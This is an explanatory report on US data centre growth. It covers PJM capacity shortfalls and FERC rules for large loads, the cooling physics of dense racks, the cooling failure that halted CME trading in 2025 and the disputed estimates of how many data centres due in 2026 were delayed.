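Accredited capacity is a power station's maximum output, reduced to reflect how reliably it performs when the grid is under stress. The reserve covers breakdowns and unexpectedly extreme weather. PJM aims for no more than one shortage event in ten years. PJM (2025) equated this target with a reserve margin of 20% above peak demand. By that rule of thumb, a 500 MW data centre needs about 600 MW of power stations to supply it.

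PJM secures capacity through auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. Its latest auction, for June 2028 to May 2029, left it with 149,182 MW of accredited capacity, 6,831 MW short of the roughly 156,000 MW it needed, as the local news site MyChesCo reported in *PJM Capacity Auction Leaves 6,831-MW Reliability Gap*. The auction for the previous year fell short by 6,623 MW.

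PJM still projects a reserve margin of 14.7% for 2028, which is enough for most peak days. But the risk of a shortage is higher than PJM's standard allows, and every data centre that connects without new generation adds to it.

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW of that. Supply grew by only 1.3 GW between the two auctions. Both ended at the maximum price FERC allowed, which was $325 per megawatt per day in the more recent one. At that price, capacity for a 500 MW site costs roughly $60 million a year. Based on Epoch AI's cost figures and a PUE of 1.2, the site's chips and networks would lose about $2 billion in value over the same year. Higher capacity prices would therefore do little to discourage data centres, but other customers would have to pay them too.

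SemiAnalysis forecasts the same problem nationally, with US headroom already close to zero and turning negative by 2027. The country is adding barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after retirements, and factories and other customers need some of that. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 alone. It concludes that on-site generation will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. The firm sells the model behind this forecast, and some regions may still have room even if the country as a whole does not. Still, its date for the shortfall agrees with PJM's auction results.

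Faster studies may not lead to more power stations. In August 2026, PJM accepted 715 generation and storage projects for study, totalling 201.5 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Projects totalling another 51 GW had already finished the process and signed connection agreements, but PJM said that many of these were not being built or had faced delays with state permits and equipment.

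### Requests for data centres that may never exist

These forecasts probably count some demand more than once. A developer that does not know which utility can serve it fastest has good reason to ask several, then build where it gets the first good offer. If three utilities each judge the same 500 MW project plausible and include it in their forecasts, PJM may plan for 1,500 MW. The duplicates also enter the network studies, where they can make unneeded upgrades look necessary.

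After the July auction, PJM planned a one-off emergency purchase of up to 6,831 MW of capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

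A reduction of more than 6 GW within months, equivalent to about twelve 500 MW sites, suggests that the earlier forecasts were badly inflated. But the projects may have been delayed rather than invented, because a utility also lowers its forecast for 2028 when a real data centre slips to 2030. The US Energy Department wants PJM to track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, as Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. These records would help distinguish delayed projects from invented ones.

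PJM's independent market monitor wanted a stricter remedy, a formal queue that would keep large loads off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. The monitor filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025 about PJM's authority to turn loads away. FERC denied the complaint, according to the trade publication RTO Insider.

### What FERC has ordered

Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC on 23 October 2025 to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on whether customers that agree to be cut off should have their connection studies finished faster, perhaps within 60 days. It also asked whether customers with large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

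FERC acted first on co-location, in which a data centre connects directly to a power station on the customer's side of the grid connection. A deal with an existing nuclear plant, for example, is quick but can take away capacity that other customers rely on. On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's co-location rules unreasonable and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, existing power stations may not withdraw capacity until the upgrades that keep the grid reliable are in service, and their owners have to pay for those upgrades. FERC largely upheld this order in June 2026, the National Law Review reported.

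On 18 June 2026, FERC turned to large loads in general. It sent "show-cause" orders to six grid operators, including PJM, which had to either justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, explain what FERC wanted for loads of at least 50 MW:

- studies that take 60 to 90 days
- financial commitments that increase as a project advances, to deter speculative requests
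- agreements that make large customers contribute to upgrades even if they end up using less power than planned
- non-firm service for customers willing to reduce their use of the grid

Wilson and Li, lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, expect the orders to shorten the backlog eventually but to have little immediate effect on data centres. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

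The grid operators had 60 days, until 17 August, to respond. On 28 July, PJM asked FERC to put its case on hold while it worked out new procedures. Five of the operators submitted detailed proposals in November, as Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

PJM filed its Fast Energization proposal on 16 November. Under it, PJM would study new power stations and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. Developers would have to put up money earlier, after a quick first screening that gives them an idea of what to expect. PJM would also publish the cost of upgrades that data centres cause, so that states could bill the data centres for it. According to PJM Inside Lines, PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, which would be by mid-March 2027.

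In the earlier example, if the studies took a year less, the transformers would arrive in June 2028 instead of June 2029, but the developer would still miss its 2027 date. The plan does not shorten the delivery time for transformers or guarantee that anyone builds the power stations.

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity buyers, predicts in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the plan's combined "mega queue" would slow both new generation and customer connections. Studying the two together has some merit, because a power station near a data centre can remove the need for a new line. But the withdrawal of a large power station could then upset the results for data centres in the same batch. Whether PJM can finish in a year probably depends on how many projects drop out after the first screening.

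### Connecting sooner by agreeing to be cut off

Non-firm service avoids the wait for upgrades by using the network's spare capacity. In the earlier example, the two lines can carry the data centre's 500 MW whenever both are working. The site could therefore connect without a third line if it agreed to drop to 200 MW as soon as either line failed.

FERC's December 2025 order requires PJM to offer this kind of service to co-located sites while they wait for upgrades. Fast Energization would offer interim service to other large loads too. For the longer term, the order lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of firm grid use for at least a year or choose a non-firm version. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) describes a rule against switching between the two to exploit capacity market conditions. Without it, a customer could avoid paying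 for capacity when it was expensive and return to firm service when it was cheap.

PJM tried to apply the same idea to the shortage of power stations. Under a plan it filed on 13 August 2026, data centres that started up after 1 June 2027 could connect without bringing new generating capacity, but PJM could have their load reduced in an emergency. It would first use all available generation and cut non-firm exports. Then it would tell local utilities how many megawatts to shed, and the utilities would choose which customers to cut under plans approved by their states. PJM would call on existing customers in its emergency programmes only after these cuts. A data centre could exempt itself by paying for enough new capacity to cover its load.

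FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves it largely to the states to decide whether to cut power to data centres (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). PJM had pointed out that FERC already allows the Southwest Power Pool to offer large loads conditional service until they have enough generation or network upgrades. For now, PJM has no region-wide rule for cutting power to new data centres before other customers when there isn't enough generation.

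### How much load could connect this way

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known estimate of how much constant new load the grid could serve if that load could switch off at the busiest times. It compares each region's hourly demand with its historical peaks. Across the US, it finds room for 76 GW if the new load cuts its annual energy use by 0.25%, and 126 GW if it cuts it by 1%. At 0.5%, PJM has room for 18 GW, more than half of the growth it expects from data centres by 2030.

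These figures are upper limits. The study did not model whether the lines could carry the power, so a site might still need upgrades. It also assumed that a region's power stations can meet its historical peaks with an adequate reserve, but PJM has since secured less reserve in its auctions than it needs.

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy, equivalent to 22 hours at full load, looks like a small sacrifice for a developer. For the 500 MW site, whose hardware loses about $2 billion in value a year, those hours are worth about $5 million. Leaving the same hardware idle for two years would cost over $4 billion. Training software saves its progress regularly, so with some warning a training run can stop and resume without losing much work. Answering users' questions is harder to interrupt, unless the company can send the questions to another site. Developers also have to persuade lenders and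 customers to accept an uncertain number of interruptions, and that number could rise well above the estimates if the region stays short of power stations.

Many sites would prefer to keep computing by starting their diesel generators, which would pollute the air. Running a 500 MW site on diesel for 22 hours a year takes about 11,000 megawatt-hours. Federal standards for common "Tier 2" large emergency engines allow 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour, so the site could emit up to 70 tonnes a year, some of it on hot days, when smog is worst. Federal rules also generally limit these engines to 50 hours a year outside true emergencies, not counting testing and maintenance. A site that gave up 1% of its grid energy would need the equivalent of 88 hours at full load. Sites with little backup generation would have to turn off their computers instead.

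Operators might also refuse to reduce their load during a shortage, since a company in the middle of an important training run might prefer to pay a fine. In February 2026, PJM proposed strong penalties for its new transmission services. A customer that failed to reduce its load even once would lose the service, and one that drew more from the grid than it had reserved would pay a financial penalty. Losing the service is a serious threat to a site that has no other way to connect, but it would happen only after the failure, when the grid may already be in trouble. Switches that let the utility cut the load itself would be more dependable than a customer's promise to do so.

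### How Texas differs

Most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's authority over transmission and wholesale sales, so the state can make rules that PJM has to negotiate with FERC and 13 state governments. Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025, covers new loads of at least 75 MW. Applicants must disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should expose some duplicates. They must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, a trivial sum for a gigawatt campus. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off when it is shedding firm load in an emergency.

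Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's. It relies mainly on high electricity prices during shortages to attract new power stations, so it has no binding requirement against which to measure a shortfall like PJM's 6,831 MW. SemiAnalysis finds that easier permits for on-site gas plants also draw developers to Texas, and that many of the largest developers are planning sites there with more than 5 GW of their own generation.

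## Cooling and the failure that halted CME trading in November 2025

A data centre with all the electricity it needs still has to get rid of heat. On 27 November 2025, cooling failed at a site outside Chicago, and trading in futures on oil, gold, shares and US interest rates stopped for more than 10 hours, although the building never lost power.

### Why dense racks need liquid

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge along a wire, and the resistance of the wire and the transistor turns the charge's energy into heat. Chips do no mechanical work, so almost all the energy that enters a computer hall leaves as heat, and 1 MW of computers gives off about 1 MW of heat.

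Fans can cool ordinary servers, but air holds very little heat. Warming a cubic metre of air by 10 °C takes about 12 kilojoules (kJ), while the same volume of water takes almost 42,000 kJ. At that temperature rise, a 10 kW rack needs a little under 1 cubic metre of air a second. The 227 kW Vera Rubin rack would need 19 cubic metres a second, a wind of about 50 km/h through the whole front of the cabinet. Water can remove the same heat at a flow of 5.4 litres a second.

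### From the cold plate to the outside air

The metal plates pressed against the chips are called cold plates, and fine channels run through them. The coolant in the channels is mostly water, with additives against corrosion and bacteria. Hoses carry it to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet containing pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. There, the coolant passes its heat through thin metal walls to the water in the facility loop, the pipes that serve the whole building. Keeping the two liquids apart stops dirt from the building's pipes clogging the cold plates.

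The facility loop ends in either a dry cooler or a chiller. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans, while a chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the loop to somewhere warmer. Some chillers release the heat straight into the air. Others send it through another water loop to cooling towers, where water trickles down through moving air and some of it evaporates.

The flow of water that a site needs follows from a simple equation:

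**heat removed per second = mass of water per second × specific heat × temperature rise**

The specific heat of water is 4.18 kJ per kilogram per °C. Removing 1 MW of heat, or 1,000 kJ a second, with a temperature rise of 10 °C therefore takes 1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 24 kg of water a second. The cluster of 100,000 Vera Rubin chips, with 359 MW of computing, would need 8.6 tonnes a second. That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about five minutes, although the same water recirculates.

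### How long a site can run without cooling

Suppose the chillers stop while the computers keep drawing 1 MW and the pumps keep circulating 2,000 kg of water. Warming that water by 10 °C takes 2,000 × 4.18 × 10 = 83,600 kJ. The computers give off 1,000 kJ of heat a second, so the water warms by 10 °C in about 84 seconds.

This assumes that the water mixes evenly and absorbs all the heat. In practice, the pipes absorb some too, and the chips may tolerate a rise of more than 10 °C. But if the pumps also stop, the chips can heat only the coolant already in their rack. A 227 kW rack would warm 20 kg of coolant by 10 °C in less than 4 seconds.

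A tank of cold water gives the operator more time. Cooling a 1 MW load for ten minutes takes about 14 tonnes of water at the same temperature rise, so the 359 MW cluster would need about 5,000 tonnes, or two Olympic pools. Pumps on a UPS keep the coolant moving while the generators start. Chips also slow down automatically when they get too hot, and halving their power would extend the 84 seconds to 167. As a last resort, the operator can switch the computers off, which protects the hardware but loses any work since the last save.

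Backup power for cooling can fail too. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US physics laboratory, reported that a fault in one UPS shut down all three sets of chillers and water pumps at its data centre. Staff noticed when the diesel generators started, and began turning off computers to reduce the heat. When the laboratory presented the incident, its engineers did not yet know why all three sets had stopped.

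### How CME's markets stopped

CME Group runs one of the world's largest exchanges for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It handled an average of more than 26 million contracts a day in October 2025 (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). Its main computers are in Aurora, Illinois, in a data centre that CME sold to the operator CyrusOne in 2016 and leased back for 15 years.

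Water can freeze in a cooling tower and damage it, so operators drain the towers or run them differently before a cold spell. On 26 November, the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched Aurora's towers to a cold-weather mode, according to a confidential report that Carrier Management (2025) describes. CyrusOne later said that the workers had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers, and that this overloaded the cooling system.

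CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on Thanksgiving, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. (Bloomberg's figure of 12 hours does not fit these times.) In between, the first repair attempts "further exacerbated the problem" and eventually caused a number of chillers to fail, CME said in a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). A chiller that cannot pass its heat to a tower builds up pressure and shuts itself off, which may be how a mistake with the towers made the chillers fail. Indoor temperatures passed 38 °C despite the frigid weather outside.

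The site had spare cooling. The headline of de Wet (2025), *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the design as N+2, which means two more units than the full load requires. The spare units protect against the breakdown of one or two machines, but they help much less when every chiller depends on the same towers and the same people have set those towers up wrongly. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026), a trade analysis, makes the same point about shared pipes, controls and procedures. Aurora could also use cold outdoor air for "free cooling" below −1 °C, but such systems often rely on the same towers.

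CME decided not to use its backup site near New York because the information it had pointed to a brief outage. It could not move trading there seamlessly, and its disaster recovery plan was complicated. An exchange that expects a repair within the hour has good reason to wait, and it may still have that reason an hour later if the repair still seems close. CME repeatedly told clients that a fix would come in the "near term".

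CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. Trading had largely resumed by Friday morning in the US, but CME Direct, one of the exchange's trading platforms, stayed offline for most of the day.

By Sunday, CyrusOne had installed "additional redundancy to the cooling systems", according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). The extra units may help in a future breakdown, though a shortage of units had not caused this one. CyrusOne later addressed the cause more directly by rewriting its cold-weather procedures, putting more engineers on site, increasing training and beginning to strengthen the plant in phases. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the incident also showed the danger of operating without automatic controls that can override human error. The Aurora site was about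 two decades old and did not automate critical functions.

CyrusOne had also hired the property company Jones Lang LaSalle to run about 50 North American data centres. Some prospective tenants had gone elsewhere partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own staff on site. It is unclear whether outsourcing contributed to the mistake at Aurora, and other data centre companies have similar arrangements.

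### What carries over to AI clusters

Aurora is a financial site, and its needs differ from an AI cluster's. A ten-hour stop would do less harm to a training run, which can resume from its last saved checkpoint, than to an exchange or to inference. But CME had a backup site, and few AI developers could keep a second gigawatt of chips idle in case the first overheated.

Operators of an AI cluster would also have less time to react. Aurora's operators had most of a day between the first warning and the halt, presumably because some of the cooling still worked. If a liquid-cooled hall lost all its cooling, operators would have minutes at most, so the first response has to be automatic.

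After the Aurora failure, Goldman Sachs paused a $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, and Citigroup pointed out that data centre leases can let tenants leave over cooling problems. AI developers often rent their buildings under long leases, so repeated overheating could threaten a site's financing as well as its computing.

### Repeated cooling failures at a CoreWeave site

CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs for AI, had three incidents involving cooling at one location within five weeks in late 2026. According to its status notices, copied in Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026), the first occurred on 22 October, when the site, US-EAST-15A, lost both of its utility power feeds. Within three hours the site was running on generators and the cooling was back, but some racks had already suffered a cooling-related hardware fault and needed servicing before CoreWeave could turn them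 on again.

When utility power returned, CoreWeave restarted the air-cooled machines before the liquid-cooled ones. By the evening of 23 October, most of the site's capacity was back, and CoreWeave said it did not expect the utility problem to recur. About 28 hours later, the cooling failed again, more racks shut down and the site was back on generators. Most machines were running again by 26 October, but CoreWeave did not close the incident until 3 November, more than 11 days after it began.

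The second incident started on 20 November. CoreWeave turned off some of its computers to reduce the heat, and customers reported trouble with storage, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). That site lists the duration as 17 hours and 39 minutes, while IncidentHub's *Is CoreWeave Down?* (2026) lists about two hours more. On 26 November, another cooling fault affected liquid-cooled GPUs in one hall, outages.live reported. CoreWeave gave no cause for either event in its first notices, so it is unclear whether either was connected to October's damage.

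These notices show that cooling failures interrupt AI computing and that liquid-cooled racks can take longer to recover, but they do not show that AI sites fail more often than others. Data centres for large general-purpose clouds also overheat. MongoDB's *Partial outage in Azure West Europe* (2025) records a "thermal event" that affected Microsoft's cooling three weeks before the CME halt, and ScyllaDB (2026) reported a problem with both heat and power at Amazon's Virginia data centres in May 2026.

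Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks. At Harvard, staff cut the power and water to three racks, some of which contained GPUs, after a leak. FAS Research Computing's *Shutdown nodes in 8A14, 8A16 and 8A18* reports a disruption of about 90 hours, including time spent waiting for the vendor to send someone. An AI company with its own technicians and spare parts could probably fix three racks faster, but it would have thousands of racks that could leak.

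### How much water cooling uses

A cooling tower uses much less water than the loops circulate. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2,400 kJ, so 1 MW of heat evaporates roughly 0.4 kg a second, compared with the 24 kg a second flowing past the computers. The evaporated water comes to 36,000 litres a day for each megawatt. If the 359 MW cluster relied entirely on evaporation, it would use about 13 million litres on a day at full load.

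Developers can avoid this by using dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. CyrusOne reports that 79% of its capacity uses only air-cooled chillers (*2026 Sustainability Report*, 2026). Its Aurora site, which used cooling towers, was an exception. Another company, Edged, is building a 72 MW AI data centre with waterless cooling in the same town. It expects to save more than 277 million gallons of water a year compared with a conventional site (Tarre, *Edged tops out second Aurora data centre in Chicago*, 2026).

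Edged's figure, equal to about 1.05 billion litres, is generous. Removing 72 MW of heat by evaporation for a whole year would take about 950 million litres, and cooling towers also flush away some water to remove salts. Edged therefore seems to be comparing against a conventional site that runs at full load all year and removes all its heat by evaporation. At the 60–80% average use that Epoch AI estimates for large AI sites, the saving would be a fifth to two-fifths smaller. Compared with one of CyrusOne's air-cooled sites, it would be close to zero.

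### Hot weather and the share of site power

Waterless cooling works less well in hot weather, because the heat a radiator removes depends on how much warmer the water is than the air. If water enters a dry cooler at 50 °C and has to leave at 40 °C, its average temperature is 45 °C. On a 25 °C day, the water is on average 20 degrees warmer than the air. On a 35 °C day the difference is only 10 degrees, so the site needs roughly twice as many radiators for the same load. At 40 °C outside, no number of radiators could cool the water to 40 °C, and the operator would have to add chillers, spray water on the radiators or slow the chips down.

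Chillers also need more electricity in hot weather, when air conditioning already raises demand on the grid. The grid capacity a developer reserves for those hours cannot power chips. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 359 MW cluster needs a 503 MW connection. If better cooling lowered the PUE to 1.2, the same connection could support 419 MW of computing, enough for almost 17,000 more chips. For a developer who would wait years for more grid power, the extra computing may be worth more than the saving on the electricity bill.

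### Late chillers and shortened tests

Cooling plant comes in smaller units than the transformers that serve a whole campus, so a late delivery usually holds up only part of a site. If each chiller removes 3.5 MW of heat, the 359 MW cluster needs about 103 of them, plus spares. A missing chiller without a spare leaves 3.5 MW of computers idle. At the $5 billion a year per gigawatt estimated earlier, that hardware loses almost $50,000 in value a day, so a developer could afford to rent temporary chillers at a high price. The temporary equipment at Aurora shows that this can help in an emergency, but a few days of use is little evidence of how well it would work for months at a new AI site.

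The same costs give developers a reason to shorten commissioning, the tests that engineers run before a site opens. The engineers fill the halls with electric heaters, cut the power and check that the pumps keep running and the chillers restart in time. If the chips were already installed, skipping a week of these tests would save about $100 million on a gigawatt site. The data centre in the CME failure had been in use for nearly two decades, so the failure is not evidence of rushed commissioning.

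The CME failure shows how risky it can be to change the way a cooling plant runs. Data Center Frontier describes a related failure at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, where two halls went offline during maintenance in May 2025 while some of the backup equipment was out of use. AI campuses that open one hall while builders are still connecting the next have to make such changes repeatedly. Each new connection can affect the cooling for computers already in use, so engineers need to repeat at least some of the tests every time.

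## How far shortages delayed US data centres planned for 2026

In spring 2026, news outlets misreported a worldwide estimate of data centre delays, saying that up to half of the US data centres planned for that year would be late or cancelled. The claim sounded plausible because waits for transformers were long and regions such as PJM had too few power stations.

### Where the claim came from

Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, estimated that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due to open in 2026 could be late. The estimate came from Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects, and drew on its database of 777 sites larger than 50 MW that companies had announced since 2024. About 140 of these sites, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction in February. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although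 a large data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

"Late" meant not running by the end of 2026. Wang did not estimate how long the delays would last, so a site that opened in January 2027 would count the same as one opening in 2030. Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and expected 2026 to set a record for new capacity. Even if half of the 16 GW were late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025.

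Reaching 8 GW would still take at least 3 GW from sites where Sightline had seen no construction in February. That would require some developers to build unusually fast, or Sightline to have missed some of the construction.

The claim changed as it spread. On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Tom's Hardware then ran a headline saying that half of planned US builds "have been delayed or canceled", presenting a forecast as something that had already happened. TechSpot applied the 30–50% range to the US but kept the worldwide figures of 140 projects and 16 GW. *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), an article by the industry supplier ProLift, still repeated the "nearly half" claim in October.

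### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that expects US grid headroom to turn negative by 2027, disputed the claim in June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reported that over six months the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for rented data centres.

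Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline missed most of the construction. They find from satellite images that the two biggest cloud companies alone are building more than 5 GW. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* also gives a much higher figure than Sightline's, with over 23 GW under construction worldwide in September 2025. But webhosting.today cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's count of just 5.99 GW in the US at the end of 2025. The counts probably differ in whether they include data centres that technology companies build for their own use.

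SemiAnalysis also argues that much of the capacity counted as late was never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year. Its website offers little beyond a contact button, and satellite images show no work on the site. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its 2026 forecast, so their absence does not lower it.

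This is a sensible way to forecast supply, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, and the article promotes them throughout. Sightline has a commercial interest too, and lists the power companies NextEra and Southern Company among its clients (Sightline Climate, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the data behind the claim as carelessly made with AI coding tools, but do not show that Sightline's database was made that way.

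### How much capacity 2026 may add

A week after the rebuttal, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the US buildout would go from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". They did not say whether these were yearly additions or running totals, but they must be yearly additions. If 84 GW were the total for 2026 to 2030, only 63 GW would be added in the last four years, or about 16 GW a year, so construction would slow after 2026. That would make no sense alongside their forecast, in the same article, that data centres will buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029.

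Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) is more cautious. It uses a different database, which combines permits, company announcements and satellite images. In that database, 72% of data centres due within the next four quarters had historically opened on time. The analysts expected about 60% of scheduled capacity to open on time over the coming year, and about 50% over two years.

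That is close to Sightline's range. Even in normal times, 28% of data centres were late. Worse conditions have raised the late share to perhaps 40%, although the comparison is rough because the older figure is a share of data centres and the newer one is a share of capacity.

| Forecast | What it covers | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | New capacity worldwide, sites over 50 MW | 8–11 GW, if 30–50% of 16 GW is late |
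| Goldman Sachs | New US capacity | 13.7 GW, after allowing for delays |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | New US capacity | 21 GW |
| S&P Global | US data centre demand for utility power | 18 GW |

The last row follows from S&P Global's forecast that demand would rise 28% to 82.3 GW. S&P's total is about twice Goldman's, so the two firms are measuring different things. S&P expects demand to reach about 167 GW by 2030, an increase of 85 GW in four years. SemiAnalysis expects an increase almost as large in 2030 alone. Part of the gap arises because S&P counts only utility power, while SemiAnalysis expects most new data centres to generate their own from 2028.

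All three US forecasts exceed Sightline's figure for the whole world, which supports the complaint that its database was incomplete. Even Goldman, which accepts that delays are common, expects the US to add 60% more capacity than in 2025. But only 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter of 2026, so the remaining quarters would have to average about 75% more than that to meet Goldman's forecast. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW would require an even larger increase.

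### Why single projects slip

Individual projects do fall behind schedule, and power is only one of the reasons. In March 2025, DataOne, a developer with no track record in the US, set out to build the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the AI cloud company Nebius in four months. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running by then. It finished the first 50 MW in January or February 2026, which was months late but still faster than most projects.

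Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, has a more serious problem. Its developers planned to run it on gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines could stay within the pollution limits in the permit applications. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline that would supply the gas cross state land, and in May FERC opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects 2029.

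A site can also lose its customer. Sightline's newsletter Powerstack reported that OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW after they disagreed over financing and OpenAI repeatedly changed its forecasts of its needs. Meta soon showed interest in the space. A tally of cancellations might include this expansion even if another AI company ends up using it.

Delays seem to be worst among smaller and newer developers, Wang told Latitude Media. The biggest cloud companies have long-term contracts for electrical equipment and can move a project to another site they own. But in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, a September review for the trade publication Utility Dive, Martucci (2026) found that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment threatened even projects backed by big technology companies.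 The review cites Goldman's forecast that 50–60% of planned capacity will open on time and gives no separate estimate of the delays.

### Whether total computing grows more slowly

A delayed data centre does not necessarily slow the growth of AI computing, because its chips can go to another site that has power. Power limits total AI computing only when manufacturers make more chips than data centres have the electricity to run.

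By that test, power was probably not the main limit in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and an overview from the same month says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Companies would have less reason to compete for chips if they had nowhere to run them. Epoch's estimate relies on chip sales, though, so it may include chips that have no data centre yet. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF sees more than enough chip manufacturing under way to meet demand. If that is right, power will matter more as the chips arrive.

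*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing, but the paper assumes this rather than showing it. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The IEA's November 2026 projection for the world's data centres, slightly above its previous one, fits better with Epoch's view. However, a worldwide projection could hide a slowdown in the US, and even rapid growth in computing could have been faster with plentiful power.

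Other shortages are harder to separate from the lack of power. Goldman names supply chain and labour problems as the most common causes of delay, and a shortage of electricians can also delay a site's power connection. Memory has been scarce too. According to webhosting.today, the largest cloud companies secured it with long-term contracts, while smaller ones had to bargain for the rest.

A lack of money has not yet stopped the buildout. Epoch AI estimated that spending on data centres and equipment by five of the largest technology companies was on course in the third quarter of 2026 to overtake the cash from their operations. That makes them more dependent on borrowing. But Epoch concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier AI.

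Local opposition is growing. In a Gallup poll cited in Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard most bans as irrelevant to 2026 because they affect places with few serious projects. Maine, whose governor vetoed a state-wide ban in April, had less than 5 MW planned. New York's governor enacted a moratorium in the summer to give regulators up to a year to write new rules. Such measures could limit growth more in 2028 than in 2026, since sites due to open in 2026 should already have permits.

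The power shortage could also get worse. Bank of America expects data centre demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). Business Report counts 183 GW of proposed US projects that have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, and roughly 600 GW whose developers are still looking for power, though many of the latter projects will be duplicates or speculation.

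### Whether the largest training run is smaller

The largest training runs depend on the biggest sites and the richest companies, so they could keep growing even if shortages slowed the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. The record for computing has grown 3.3-fold a year. Chips becoming roughly 40% more efficient each year would explain about that much difference.

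Leading AI developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch points out that the leading developers' share cannot keep rising indefinitely. Once a few companies use most of the chips, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows.

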